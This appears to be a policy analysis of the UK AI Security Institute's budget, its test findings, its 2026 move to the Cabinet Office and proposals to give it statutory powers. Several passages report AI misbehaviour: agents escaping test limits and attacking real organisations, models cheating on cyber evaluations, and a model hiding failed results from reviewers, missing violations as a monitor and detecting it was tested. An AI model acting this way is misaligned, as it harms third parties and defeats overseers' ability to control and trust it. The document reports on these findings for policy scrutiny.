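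The same Budget created other bodies with related jobs, whose funding is separate from the institute's. It provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate AI agents that go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). A new AI Biosecurity Lab was to receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

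The institute's actual spending is much harder to establish, because none of these announcements gives it for any year. DSIT warned that its plans were a guide and might not match the final accounts, and it had kept the right to move money between years and to take it from programmes that underspent. In 2024–25 DSIT as a whole spent £735.5 million less than its estimate, according to the National Audit Office's *DSIT overview 2024-25* (2025), but that figure doesn't show whether the institute underspent.

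The British institute had about eight times as much money a year as its American counterpart. Its annual budget was £60 million, or about $80 million at the exchange rate used by The New York Times, which reported that the American institute would receive about $10 million in 2026. The newspaper also reported that the British institute had £360 million of government backing, but given the annual budget, that figure must cover several years.

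### Findings unwelcome to companies with government agreements

DSIT signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. The institute went on to publish results about both companies' models, some of them embarrassing.

| Date in 2026 | Model and developer | Result | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic | Continued improvement on short hacking exercises and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps | The institute |
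| Between 28 April and 5 May | GPT-5.5, OpenAI | One of the strongest models tested on cyber tasks, and the second to complete one of the simulated attacks from start to finish | The institute |
| May | OpenAI's newest ChatGPT | The institute's staff got past its safeguards against hacking advice in about six hours | The New York Times |
| Between 23 July and 28 September | Mythos 5, Anthropic | During a routine cyber test, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations | The institute |
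| 28 September | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | In simulations, carried out unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models | The institute |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI | Solved the institute's most advanced cyber test in 5 hours and 18 minutes | The institute |

The AI Security Institute did not name the model in the third-quarter incident until 23 October, in a post examining why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. The incident was at least as embarrassing for the institute as for Anthropic, because the agents had got out of control during the institute's own test. The institute still published the report, then described the security changes it had made.

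A result about ability can be good news for the developer. A company that sells AI to programmers may be pleased to hear that its model is among the strongest a government has tested, and Anthropic had itself advertised the danger of Mythos. Failed safeguards and attacks on targets that nobody told the model to attack are harder to present as achievements. The best example of candour in the table is therefore the finding that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, behaved worse than its predecessors in making such attacks. The institute reported this even though OpenAI had a memorandum with the government and had given £5.6 million to the institute's alignment fund.

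However, that finding came out after the institute had left DSIT, and the evidence from the DSIT period is thinner. The institute's reports on Mythos and GPT-5.5 mainly covered what the models could do. In November 2025 it described its tests of three Claude models for misalignment. On 21 July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in every one of its cyber evaluations, but its summary did not single out a company.

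The institute tended not to say which companies' models had weak safeguards. In his review of 2025, Beaumont wrote that work with OpenAI and Anthropic had uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, but he didn't say how many each company had. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) explains that the Trends Report gives combined results for more than 30 models. There is a good reason to leave out names, since criminals could use a published ranking of safeguards to choose which chatbot to try first, but it also means that a hospital choosing between two suppliers can't learn from the institute which one has the weaker protections.

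Google DeepMind signed the widest agreement of the three companies. None of the titles and summaries on the institute's blog up to October 2026 names a Google model as the subject of an evaluation, but none names a model from Meta or xAI either, and neither of those companies had a memorandum of this kind. The institute also let the New York Times report that it had found major safety gaps in Gemini. The absence of Google models from the blog's titles and summaries is worth continuing to monitor, but it is weak evidence that the institute favours Google.

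Ministers also publicised the institute's alarming finding that AI was rapidly getting better at complex cyber attacks, citing it in the UK government's May 2026 press release, *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Such a finding can embarrass a company but still suit the government, because it shows why the country needs the institute and agreements with its allies. A finding that embarrassed ministers, such as a serious fault in the assistant that Anthropic was helping to build for GOV.UK, would be a better test of DSIT's restraint, but none has been published.

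Findings that the institute never published are impossible to count. Until December 2025 it shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies, according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It had by then tested more than 30 models, but the titles and summaries on its blog had named only five as subjects of an evaluation: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Most of the missing results were probably unremarkable or too sensitive to release, but an outsider cannot distinguish those from any that were withheld because somebody found them inconvenient.

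### What caused the changes

The institute stayed in DSIT when it changed its name, so being in that department can't by itself explain why its work changed between 2024 and 2025. The more likely causes are the growth policy that DSIT led from January 2025, the government's turn to national security, and advances in AI models, each of which would have changed the institute in somewhat different ways.

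After the institute changed its name in February 2025, its blog published no posts that year mainly about models' hacking ability. About a dozen posts on cyber attack or defence followed between February and October 2026, as models began to complete whole simulated attacks. The timing suggests that the models' progress mattered more than the new name, since a turn to national security should have produced more cyber research sooner. However, research takes time to appear, and the staff may have done more for the security agencies in private. The institute was also publishing more overall, with 41 posts in those nine months compared with 23 in the whole of 2024. Growth policy doesn't obviously explain this pattern.

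The increase in alignment and control research supports the same conclusion more clearly. If "security" had meant only crime and hostile states, this research should have shrunk. A department interested only in growth would have had little use for mathematical work on the honesty of future AI systems, though ministers could argue that people will buy more AI if it is reliable. The research grew, as would be expected when models advance, because better models are harder to supervise. Neither this increase nor the one in cyber testing can be attributed to the institute's place in DSIT, and much of the alignment money came from outside the British government.

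By contrast, the turn to national security explains the new crime team much better than advances in AI models do. Kyle announced the team along with the institute's new name, and the Home Office was its partner. More capable models can certainly help criminals, but the institute's first crime tests included questions about embezzlement, which people committed long before AI. Growth policy explains little here, and a minister in almost any department could have set up the same team.

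The institute was already doing less work on bias as its staff turned to newer dangers, roughly as one would expect when models advance. The formal exclusion of bias from its remit is better explained by the turn to national security than by advances in models, while growth policy could have been a reason to keep bias or to exclude it. The exclusion can't be attributed to DSIT in particular, because a home secretary or a minister for the Cabinet Office could have narrowed a directorate's remit just as easily.

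Growth policy most clearly influenced the institute's research on society. In February 2026 the institute published a pilot study, done alongside the government's new Future of Work Unit, of how much AI raises workers' productivity on common tasks. A department trying to spread AI through the economy would want to know this, but a security service would not. The question also becomes more pressing as models improve, and it matters as much to people worried about losing their jobs as it does to ministers. Growth policy does not explain the persuasion research. Advances in AI models explain it well, and national security explains it only if the concern is foreign propaganda.

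Being in DSIT probably had its largest effect on the institute's budget. The growth plan had promised an increase, and faster progress in AI and a turn to national security would also have led one to expect it, but DSIT planned a small cut followed by four flat years. The institute had to share the department's research budget with universities, satellites and weather forecasting, and with about 100 staff, it was unlikely to be the top priority. No document shows that ministers limited its funding to protect AI companies, and ordinary competition for funds is enough to explain the figures.

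The institute received £120 million within months of leaving the department. The move to the Cabinet Office may not explain the money, because a Technology Secretary would also have had a strong case for more funding by the time the Treasury announced it. That summer and autumn, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had caused security incidents during testing. On 22 October, two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world shut down websites because AI had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

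## The move to the Cabinet Office in July 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026, after Keir Starmer resigned, and announced the break-up of DSIT the same day. He dismissed Liz Kendall, its Secretary of State, and promoted one of her junior ministers, Kanishka Narayan, who became the first British AI minister to attend Cabinet, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. Two days later the UK government published a fact sheet on where the department's work would go. The institute went to the Cabinet Office, along with much of the government's work on promoting AI.

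### Where DSIT's functions went

Burnham split DSIT among three departments. Science and innovation went to the Department for Business and Trade, which became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, or BIST. Online safety, telecoms and the Government Digital Service went to the culture department, now the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The Cabinet Office took AI strategy, public-sector AI adoption and the institute.

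Burnham also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. It contains No 10, a new "No 10 North" that handles regional growth, and the parts of the Cabinet Office that serve the prime minister. That week, ministers placed the institute in the Cabinet Office in the fact sheet, but in the new office in a press release. The institute's official government page names the Cabinet Office. The difference probably matters little, because the two overlap.

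| Responsibility | Until July 2026 | Since July 2026 | How clear the change is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institute | DSIT | Cabinet Office | Stated in the fact sheet |
| AI strategy | DSIT | Cabinet Office, through the AI Taskforce | Stated |
| AI adoption in the public sector | DSIT | Cabinet Office, through the AI Taskforce | Stated, although the Government Digital Service went to the culture department |
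| AI Opportunities Action Plan | DSIT | Probably the AI Taskforce | Inferred from the Taskforce's remit |
| Sovereign AI Fund | DSIT | Shared between the Cabinet Office and BIST | Reported in the press; absent from the fact sheet |
| Science funding | DSIT | BIST | Stated in general terms |
| Online safety | DSIT | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | Stated |

Ministers did not say who would lead the Action Plan or which department would finish its remaining actions, either in the fact sheet or in the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), the press release that launched the AI Taskforce on 24 July. The Taskforce is the most likely to lead it, because its "fundamental purpose" is to direct and carry out the government's AI strategy. Narayan, who leads the Taskforce, would then be in charge of the plan. But parts of the plan depend on other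 departments. For example, BIST now has the science budget, and No 10 North has local growth policy, which could affect the AI Growth Zones.

It is also hard to tell who runs the Taskforce. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic and a DSIT minister until July, chairs it and reports directly to the prime minister. Narayan leads it, but it also reports to him and to Antonia Romeo, the Cabinet Secretary and head of the civil service. In August the government appointed Ollie Ilott as the director general in charge, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026) pointed out that the government gave few details of what the Taskforce would do.

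### The government's reasons and the objections

Ministers defended the break-up as a way to get more growth from technology. The government wrote in the fact sheet that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy", and that DSIT's functions would do more good in departments where they could have the most direct effect. Jonathan Reynolds, the Secretary of State for BIST, said the change brought technology closer to industrial policy, according to the business publication Raconteur.

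Ministers gave no separate reason for moving the institute. In the fact sheet, they described the Taskforce's work on growth and the urgency of spreading AI through the civil service, then wrote that "to deliver this step change" they would move AI strategy, public-sector adoption and the institute to the Cabinet Office. They did not mention protecting the institute's testing from officials who promote AI. The institute seems to have moved because it was part of the AI portfolio.

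The Institute for Government, a think tank, objected at once. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop called the decision "a mistake". She argued that DSIT was a rare example of a new department with a clear logic, and that it had only just recovered from the disruption of its creation. Reorganisations require new IT systems and adjustments to civil servants' pay, and the government loses a great deal of work. She estimated that the total cost, including lost work, can reach hundreds of millions of pounds.

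Dunlop also doubted that the Cabinet Office would be better at spreading AI through government. The Government Digital Service had struggled to modernise other departments when it was based there. She thought DSIT's great advantage was that it could consider AI together with other new technologies and the state's own digital systems. She conceded that DSIT had at first lacked influence over other departments, which gives Burnham's decision some support, but she thought the prime minister should have given the department more backing instead.

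Two people who had helped to build the institute also objected. Matt Clifford, the author of the Action Plan, called the abolition "a big mistake" that would waste valuable time, and Ian Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, Raconteur reported. That risk is especially relevant to the institute, whose researchers could earn far more elsewhere. Raconteur described Hogarth as the institute's chair, although DSIT had listed his term as ending in December 2025. If he was still chair, his public criticism of the prime minister's decision would be a modest sign that the institute's leaders felt free to speak.

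Business leaders mostly complained about delay. Raconteur reported industry estimates that the reorganisation could take up six months, and Kendall had warned in January that Britain had only two years to secure a foothold in AI. Critics worried that the government would promote AI less effectively. None of these objections concerned the institute's independence or whether the government would now test AI more honestly.

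### How a prime minister could move the institute

Burnham moved the institute through a machinery-of-government change, a prime minister's decision to create, merge, abolish or move departments or their functions. Because the institute was a directorate, he did not need an Act of Parliament to move it and had no corporation to transfer or board to consult.

Unlike the institute, ARIA, the research funding agency, exists under an Act. It needed a new sponsoring minister when DSIT disappeared, but its existence and basic duties did not depend on the prime minister's plans for Whitehall. If Parliament had given the institute its own duties in an Act, they would have continued wherever ministers put it, although the Act would not have saved DSIT or necessarily kept the institute in that department.

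In the same reorganisation, the government decided to create a OneGov Delivery Agency to run some of its operational services "at arm's length", including civil service pensions, security vetting and the Government Car Service. Ministers were therefore willing to set up an arm's-length body while they were moving the institute, though they did not make the institute one. They wanted the agency to provide efficient services, which is a different aim from scientific independence. Still, the decision weakens any claim that they were too busy that week to consider the institute's status.

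The move didn't obviously harm the institute's work. It kept publishing, and in the autumn it obtained a share of £120 million in new Treasury money. But a prime minister who could bring it to the centre of government in two days could also send it to BIST, merge it with the Taskforce or close it. Dunlop observed that Burnham had mostly returned DSIT's functions to where they had been before 2023, so a successor might reverse his changes too.

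### Promotion and testing after the move

The move removed one part of the old conflict of interest, because the institute left a department that existed largely to produce growth. Reynolds, who now runs the department that supports technology companies and attracts their business, has no authority over the institute. The Government Digital Service, which runs GOV.UK, is in the culture department, so if the institute reported a serious fault in the website's AI assistant, it would probably embarrass a department other than its own.

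But much of the responsibility for promoting AI moved to the Cabinet Office along with the institute. The Cabinet Office leads on AI strategy and on AI adoption across the public sector. The AI Taskforce, also based there, is meant to transform public services and unlock "growth and prosperity across the country". So the institute's new department, like DSIT, is eager to use the products the institute tests.

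The Taskforce also resembles the institute's predecessor, the Foundation Model Taskforce, because ministers based both on the vaccines taskforce. Burnham's ministers kept the institute separate from the new unit but put both under one minister, and Jade Leung has a post in each.

That minister is Narayan, who holds his job jointly in the Cabinet Office and BIST and still receives questions about both the dangers of AI and investment in it. On 4 September 2026 the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to him at both departments. She asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough after OpenAI's agents had escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In the same letter she asked about Clifford's posts at ARIA and Anthropic.

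Narayan has a sharper conflict than Kendall had in one respect, because AI is his whole job. Kendall was also responsible for science and online safety, so she could have had a successful year even if AI investment disappointed. When Narayan took the job, he promised first to "reindustrialise with AI" and second to secure the country.

In the earlier hypothetical, a company is negotiating over a data centre while the institute prepares to publish a fault in the company's model. When the institute was in DSIT, the Secretary of State could have decided the timing alone. Now, if Reynolds wanted a delay, he would have to ask the Cabinet Office, so more people would know about the request and one of them might refuse it. This protection would be weaker if Narayan were responsible for the negotiations, because he works in both departments and could raise the matter with the institute himself.

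The government's investments in AI create a further difficulty. Raconteur reported that BIST and the Cabinet Office share the governance of the Sovereign AI Fund. The fund has invested in Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company owned by Alphabet, which also owns Google DeepMind, whose models the institute tests. A test result is unlikely to affect the value of a drug company much, but the difficulty would become serious if the fund bought a stake in a company whose own frontier models the institute tests. The fund has already backed Ineffable Intelligence, a new developer of AI models.

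Ministers also showed little sign of believing that security checks belong outside a growth department. In July, while moving the institute out of one, they moved the Investment Security Unit from the Cabinet Office to BIST, another growth department, which wants companies to invest. The unit examines takeovers and investments for threats to national security.

This does not mean that Narayan has played down the dangers. In early December he advised people to open a second bank account in case of cyber attacks, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. That advice suggests he was not thinking only about promoting technology. The move reduced the conflict of interest but did not remove it, and the effect of the remaining conflict depends heavily on one minister's judgment.

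### Standing and exposure

The best argument for the move is that the institute's warnings now reach people who can act on them. The dangers of AI concern hospitals, banks, the armed forces and the police, and the Technology Secretary had no authority over most of the departments responsible for them. The Cabinet Office coordinates departments. Grace Carter, a government affairs lawyer at the software company Elastic, argued in SC Magazine UK's *How The UK's Recent Cabinet Changes Could Impact Cybersecurity* that the new position gives the institute "more direct influence over cross-government decision making".

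By the end of November the institute had Burnham's attention. He promised it would publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and he offered its expertise to other countries. 10 Downing Street also announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham. Its task is to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely", so even this committee will deal with both promoting AI and safety.

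It is less certain that the institute gets this attention because it is in the Cabinet Office. It already had good access to No 10 before the move, since Leung advised the prime minister while still the institute's chief technology officer. The events of the autumn would also have made any prime minister pay attention to AI. A cyber attack took services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline in late November, and Burnham said that attackers had used AI tools. He also told MPs that November had seen more AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

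The reorganisation may have weakened the institute's connections elsewhere. Cyber security policy moved to the culture department, so the officials who write the rules are now in a different department from the researchers who measure how well AI can hack. Carter asked whether AI and cyber policy could stay coordinated. The fact sheet lists no change to the National Cyber Security Centre, the institute's main partner in this field.

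Being close to a prime minister also has political drawbacks. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. When the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report in the Commons, Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. A party leader could have asked the same question while the institute was in DSIT, but once it was part of the prime minister's own operation, he could no longer treat a dispute over access as another minister's problem. His staff also had a stronger reason to care what the institute said about the dispute.

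The institute has also become part of Burnham's diplomacy. He wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI when he hosts their summit in November 2027. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reported that Donald Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. If Britain and the United States quarrel over the compact, the White House could again ask American companies to withhold their models, and the institute would lose access to them over a policy its scientists didn't choose.

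A prime minister's interest may not last, either. The Financial Times called AI a "largely peripheral" issue for Burnham when he took office, The Week reported. His interest grew quickly in four months, and it could fade as quickly if the compact failed or another crisis took over. A body with its own legal duties could then continue much as before, but a directorate in the prime minister's department would find that harder.

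### The directors' letter of 29 November

Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell's letter to Burnham of 29 November 2026 is the clearest published example of what the institute tells a prime minister, so it is a useful test of how candid the institute is.

The directors told Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was speeding up development. They said recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones without human involvement, had come "a lot closer in recent months". They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to Self's *Burnham* (2026), they also warned him against waiting for proof, because clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was already under way.

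The fullest account of their evidence is *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology news site. The directors wrote that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. Faisal also describes the institute's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, in which the model hid failed results from reviewers. It missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it had to check, and in 51% when it could also see the written reasoning behind the behaviour it was checking. In 85% of runs, it suspected that it was being tested.

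These findings matter because companies hope to use AI models to supervise other AI models. A supervisor that misses half the violations is of little use, and one that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would in actual use. The evidence that AI is accelerating its own development is weaker. Faisal mentions Anthropic's claim that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic produced that figure itself, and nobody outside the company has audited it.

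The letter was blunt for official correspondence. In July the prime minister had promised that AI would "power a new industrial revolution". The directors told him that nobody knew how to make it reliably obedient. They also admitted how unsure they were, which suggests they were not trying only to alarm him.

Burnham used the letter fairly when he appeared before the Liaison Committee on the Monday, including the words "though remain highly uncertain" when he read out its conclusion. No 10's announcement included his warning of a tipping point but left out the directors' phrase. Burnham then asked for international agreement on human control, openness from developers, independent checks and protection against misuse.

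The committee had little time to study the letter. No 10 put it online at 3.24 that afternoon, and Self was already reporting on the hearing at 3.49. MPs may therefore have questioned Burnham about the letter when only he had read it properly. At 7.49 that evening No 10 published Burnham's own two-page letter to the committee, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026).

Publication let outsiders compare Burnham's words with the institute's, and de Zoete and Burnikell also put the letter on the institute's website. But their warning reached him just after an attack on a government department, when he was about to ask other countries for an agreement on AI. The timing suggests the letter may have been written for the hearing, though No 10 did not say whether anyone had asked for it. Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, the day before the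 letter's date.

A warning that suits a prime minister's policy is weak evidence of independence, because an institute that wanted to please the prime minister could have sent the same one. As an illustration, if an independent institute had a 90% chance of writing such a letter and a compliant one had an 80% chance, someone who initially thought the institute equally likely to be either should raise the probability of independence only from 50% to about 53%. An unwelcome finding would be much stronger evidence. If an independent institute had a 50% chance of publishing one and a compliant institute had a 5% chance, the same person should move from 50% to about 91%.

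The letter may deserve more credit than this if it helped to change Burnham's mind. According to The Week, the commentator Tom Ough wrote in UnHerd that it had taken the cyber attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. If so, the directors told him something he did not yet want to hear, and their warning suited his policy only because he changed the policy. But he was questioning company leaders about the risks before the directors signed the letter, and nobody outside No 10 can separate the letter's influence from the attack's.

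The institute's earlier disclosure that it lacked access to Mythos 5.1 is better evidence of candour, because ministers had nothing to gain from it. A letter that got in the way of Burnham's plans would be stronger evidence still. For instance, the directors might tell him that nobody could verify whether countries were obeying his Manchester Compact, or that the AI Taskforce should keep a particular model out of public services until its developer had fixed it. It would also matter whether the public could read that letter the next day.

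## Proposals to give the institute a legal basis and distance from ministers

Labour won the 2024 election with a promise to regulate the developers of the most powerful AI models by law. Six months later, ministers also promised to give the institute a legal basis. They had done neither by the end of 2026. By then, parliamentary committees wanted much more than ministers had first offered, but most of their proposals concerned a new regulator and could have left the institute as a directorate within the department.

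### A promise without a bill

The blogger oliritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, quotes the manifesto's pledge of "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The pledge concerns companies, so a government could keep it by giving powers to a body other than the institute. A government could also give the institute a legal basis in an Act without imposing binding rules on any company.

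In May 2024 the Commons science committee told the next government to be ready to legislate if regulators lacked the powers to protect the public from AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*.

Late in 2024 Kyle reportedly went further and promised to make the institute an arm's-length body. This was the only ministerial promise that would have made the institute more independent of its minister. But it comes from press reports, so its exact wording and conditions are uncertain, and the government used different language in its formal papers a few weeks later.

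In its response to the Action Plan in January 2025, the government said it intended to make the institute a "statutory body" that spring. In its response to the science committee the same month, it agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised to consult on it shortly. It said the statutory footing would strengthen the institute's voluntary collaboration with developers and support international work on safety, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Even at its strongest, the official promise was modest, because ministers did not offer the institute a right to demand a model, and a statutory body can still take orders from a minister.

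The government introduced no bill in spring 2025. An MP asked about regulatory powers for the institute on 25 March, and Feryal Clark replied six days later that the government was "clear in its ambition to bring forward legislation" (Parallel Parliament). This ambition had no deadline. In July, when another MP asked about statutory powers, she wrote that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament). This didn't really answer the question. A health regulator can check how a hospital uses a chatbot, but that gives nobody a right to examine the underlying model before its developer releases it.

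By January 2026 ministers were defending voluntary testing on its merits. In a Lords debate that month, the minister credited close collaboration with the companies for the institute's tests of more than 30 models and added, "we think this is the best way to proceed", according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). A year earlier the government had wanted a law to support this collaboration, but it now treated the collaboration as a reason not to need one.

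On 28 April 2026 Narayan, then a DSIT minister, gave what appears to be the latest written answer on the institute's role. He wrote that its job was to build an evidence base on AI risks and inform government decisions (Parallel Parliament). The Cabinet Office does not seem to have published an answer on the institute's legal status since taking it over.

Peers kept calling for legislation. Lord Holmes did so in June 2026, quoting the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that the government's approach was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes", according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026). He also wanted companies to appoint officers responsible for AI. The prime minister changed in July, but in September Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported no movement on a bill under Burnham. No minister seems to have formally withdrawn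 the promise of January 2025.

### Proposals to change the institute itself

The campaign group ControlAI made the boldest proposal. In a briefing written while DSIT still existed, it proposed turning the institute into "an independent AI regulator under" that department, with authority to enforce safety standards on frontier models. The institute would have had a new legal form, duties and powers, but it would have stayed under the same department. It could therefore have ordered a company to fix a model while the department was asking that company to build a data centre. ControlAI also cited the government's response to the Action Plan as a promise of this change, but ministers had promised a statutory body, not a regulator.

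In *Safety first?* (May 2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute focused more on the powers of the government's institute than on its legal form. It argued that the government institute's approach was failing to provide proper assurance that AI systems were safe. It wanted new statutory powers to replace voluntary access, and more testing of AI in particular settings with the regulators who know those settings.

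A public petition of May 2025 called for a statutory institute with legal authority to evaluate models before they reached the British market, and for the institute to place teams inside other regulators. It had only 15 signatures when Parallel Parliament recorded it in *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body* (2025).

Cavanaugh and Camilleri would widen the institute's role through ministerial decisions, without changing the law. They want it to help British companies become trusted testers of AI, building on Inspect, its free testing software, which several other national institutes already use. The institute could also help set requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service could certify those that met them. They see this as a way for the institute to stay useful if its early access to models becomes unreliable, but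 it would also give the institute a direct role in growing an industry.

### Proposals for a new regulator

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, called for an AI Bill and a new body to act as the single AI regulator. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* notes that developers deal with the institute voluntarily and that the institute "has no statutory power". The committee also found that existing regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block their release. The new regulator would be independent, have its own basis in law, and be able to set codes of practice, require transparency and impose sanctions, as ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports. Riskier systems would face heavier obligations, and Parliament would ban some uses outright, such as subliminal techniques.

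Liam Byrne's committee, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, produced the most detailed plan. It finally questioned the institute on 13 October, the same day as former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and current representatives of four developers, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published five weeks later, lists ten gaps in British safeguards, the second of which is the lack of statutory powers to access models.

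The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator "distinct from AISI". The regulator could require independent checks of companies' safety claims, pause risky training, block a release or suspend a service, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Ministers would decide which risks the country should accept, the institute would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules.

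This division of work is sensible, but it makes the institute's position more important. A bad test result now leads to a conversation with the developer, whereas under the committee's plan it could lead to a ban. The company would have a much stronger reason to dispute the result, and a minister who wanted the company's investment would have a stronger reason to take an interest. Yet the committee's main recommendations would not require the institute to leave the Cabinet Office.

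Two other measures before Parliament would not change the institute's status or create a new regulator. In September 2026 Alex Sobel, who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, introduced a private member's bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prohibit artificial superintelligence. The bill has no government support, and private members' bills rarely become law. Peers proposed amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems as a last resort. The government rejected the shutdown power, and the Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain could not "simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq (2026).

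| Proposal | Institute's legal form | Institute's duties | Powers over companies | Institute's reporting line | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government, January 2025 | Statutory body | Support voluntary testing and international work | None announced | Not stated | The institute |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024 | Not specified | More testing in particular settings | Statutory powers to replace voluntary access | Not specified | The institute, working with regulators |
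| ControlAI | Regulator | Regulate and oversee frontier models | Enforcement of safety standards | Still under DSIT | The institute |
| Petition, May 2025 | Statutory body | Test models before British release; advise from inside regulators | Legal authority to evaluate | Not stated | The institute |
| Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026 | No change | Support the AI testing industry | None | No change | The institute |
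| Joint Committee on Human Rights, September 2026 | No change announced | No change announced | Codes, transparency rules and sanctions, held by the new body | No change announced | A new regulator |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, November 2026 | No change announced | Supply evidence for ministers' decisions | Access to models; power to pause training and block release, held by the new body | No change announced | A new regulator |
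| Sobel's bill, September 2026 | No change | No change | Ban on superintelligence; government monitoring of its precursors | No change | A prohibition |
| Peers' amendments, 2026 | No change | No change | Emergency shutdown, held by the Secretary of State | No change | A ministerial power |

Only the proposals in the first five rows concern the institute, and none of them would clearly remove it from ministers' control. Kyle's reported promise in late 2024 is still the closest anyone in government has come to that.

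### Who withheld what in September 2026

The interruption in access to American models shows what the proposed powers might achieve. In August 2026 Narayan said Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. But earlier that year the American government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, Business Standard reported. In July the Commons science committee concluded that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for such technology, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*.

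Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model, saying when it announced the model that only a set of American organisations could use it. The company added that it was working with the American government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad, according to *ΗΠΑ* on the Greek news site enikos.gr. In a September letter to a parliamentary committee, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model but pointed out that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

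Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and described this as its policy for "every new frontier model".

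Anthropic had withheld a model from the institute. OpenAI had received a request, but the reports name no model that it withheld. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*, counted the news as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. But Politico's report was about a request from the White House, and it identified only one missing Anthropic model, Mythos 5.1.

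It is less clear whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because the White House asked it to. Anthropic's reference to working with the American government and the official's description of a standing policy both suggest that it did. The institute's early access to GPT-6 Astra seems to be evidence against this, unless American officials had already finished reviewing that model or made their request later. Anthropic declined to comment on Politico's report.

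The length of the interruption is also uncertain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days measures the gap between two news stories, Politico's report and the Telegraph's report of 11 October that the White House had reversed course. The institute had been without Mythos 5.1 since earlier in September. When Narayan announced on 12 October that it was testing the latest models, he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the White House's reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. His announcement showed that the arrangement was working again, but not that the institute had received Mythos 5.1.

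Diplomacy seems to have restored access. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan credited several weeks of talks with the American government and the companies, including at the United Nations in New York and at a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland. He said the talks were meant to "retain" access, and so avoided admitting that any had been lost. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* called the result a reversal of the White House's ban and credited the minister's lobbying.

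### What a British law could have compelled

Only legislation could give the institute the power to compel access, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue. That power might or might not have worked in September, depending on how Parliament had drafted it.

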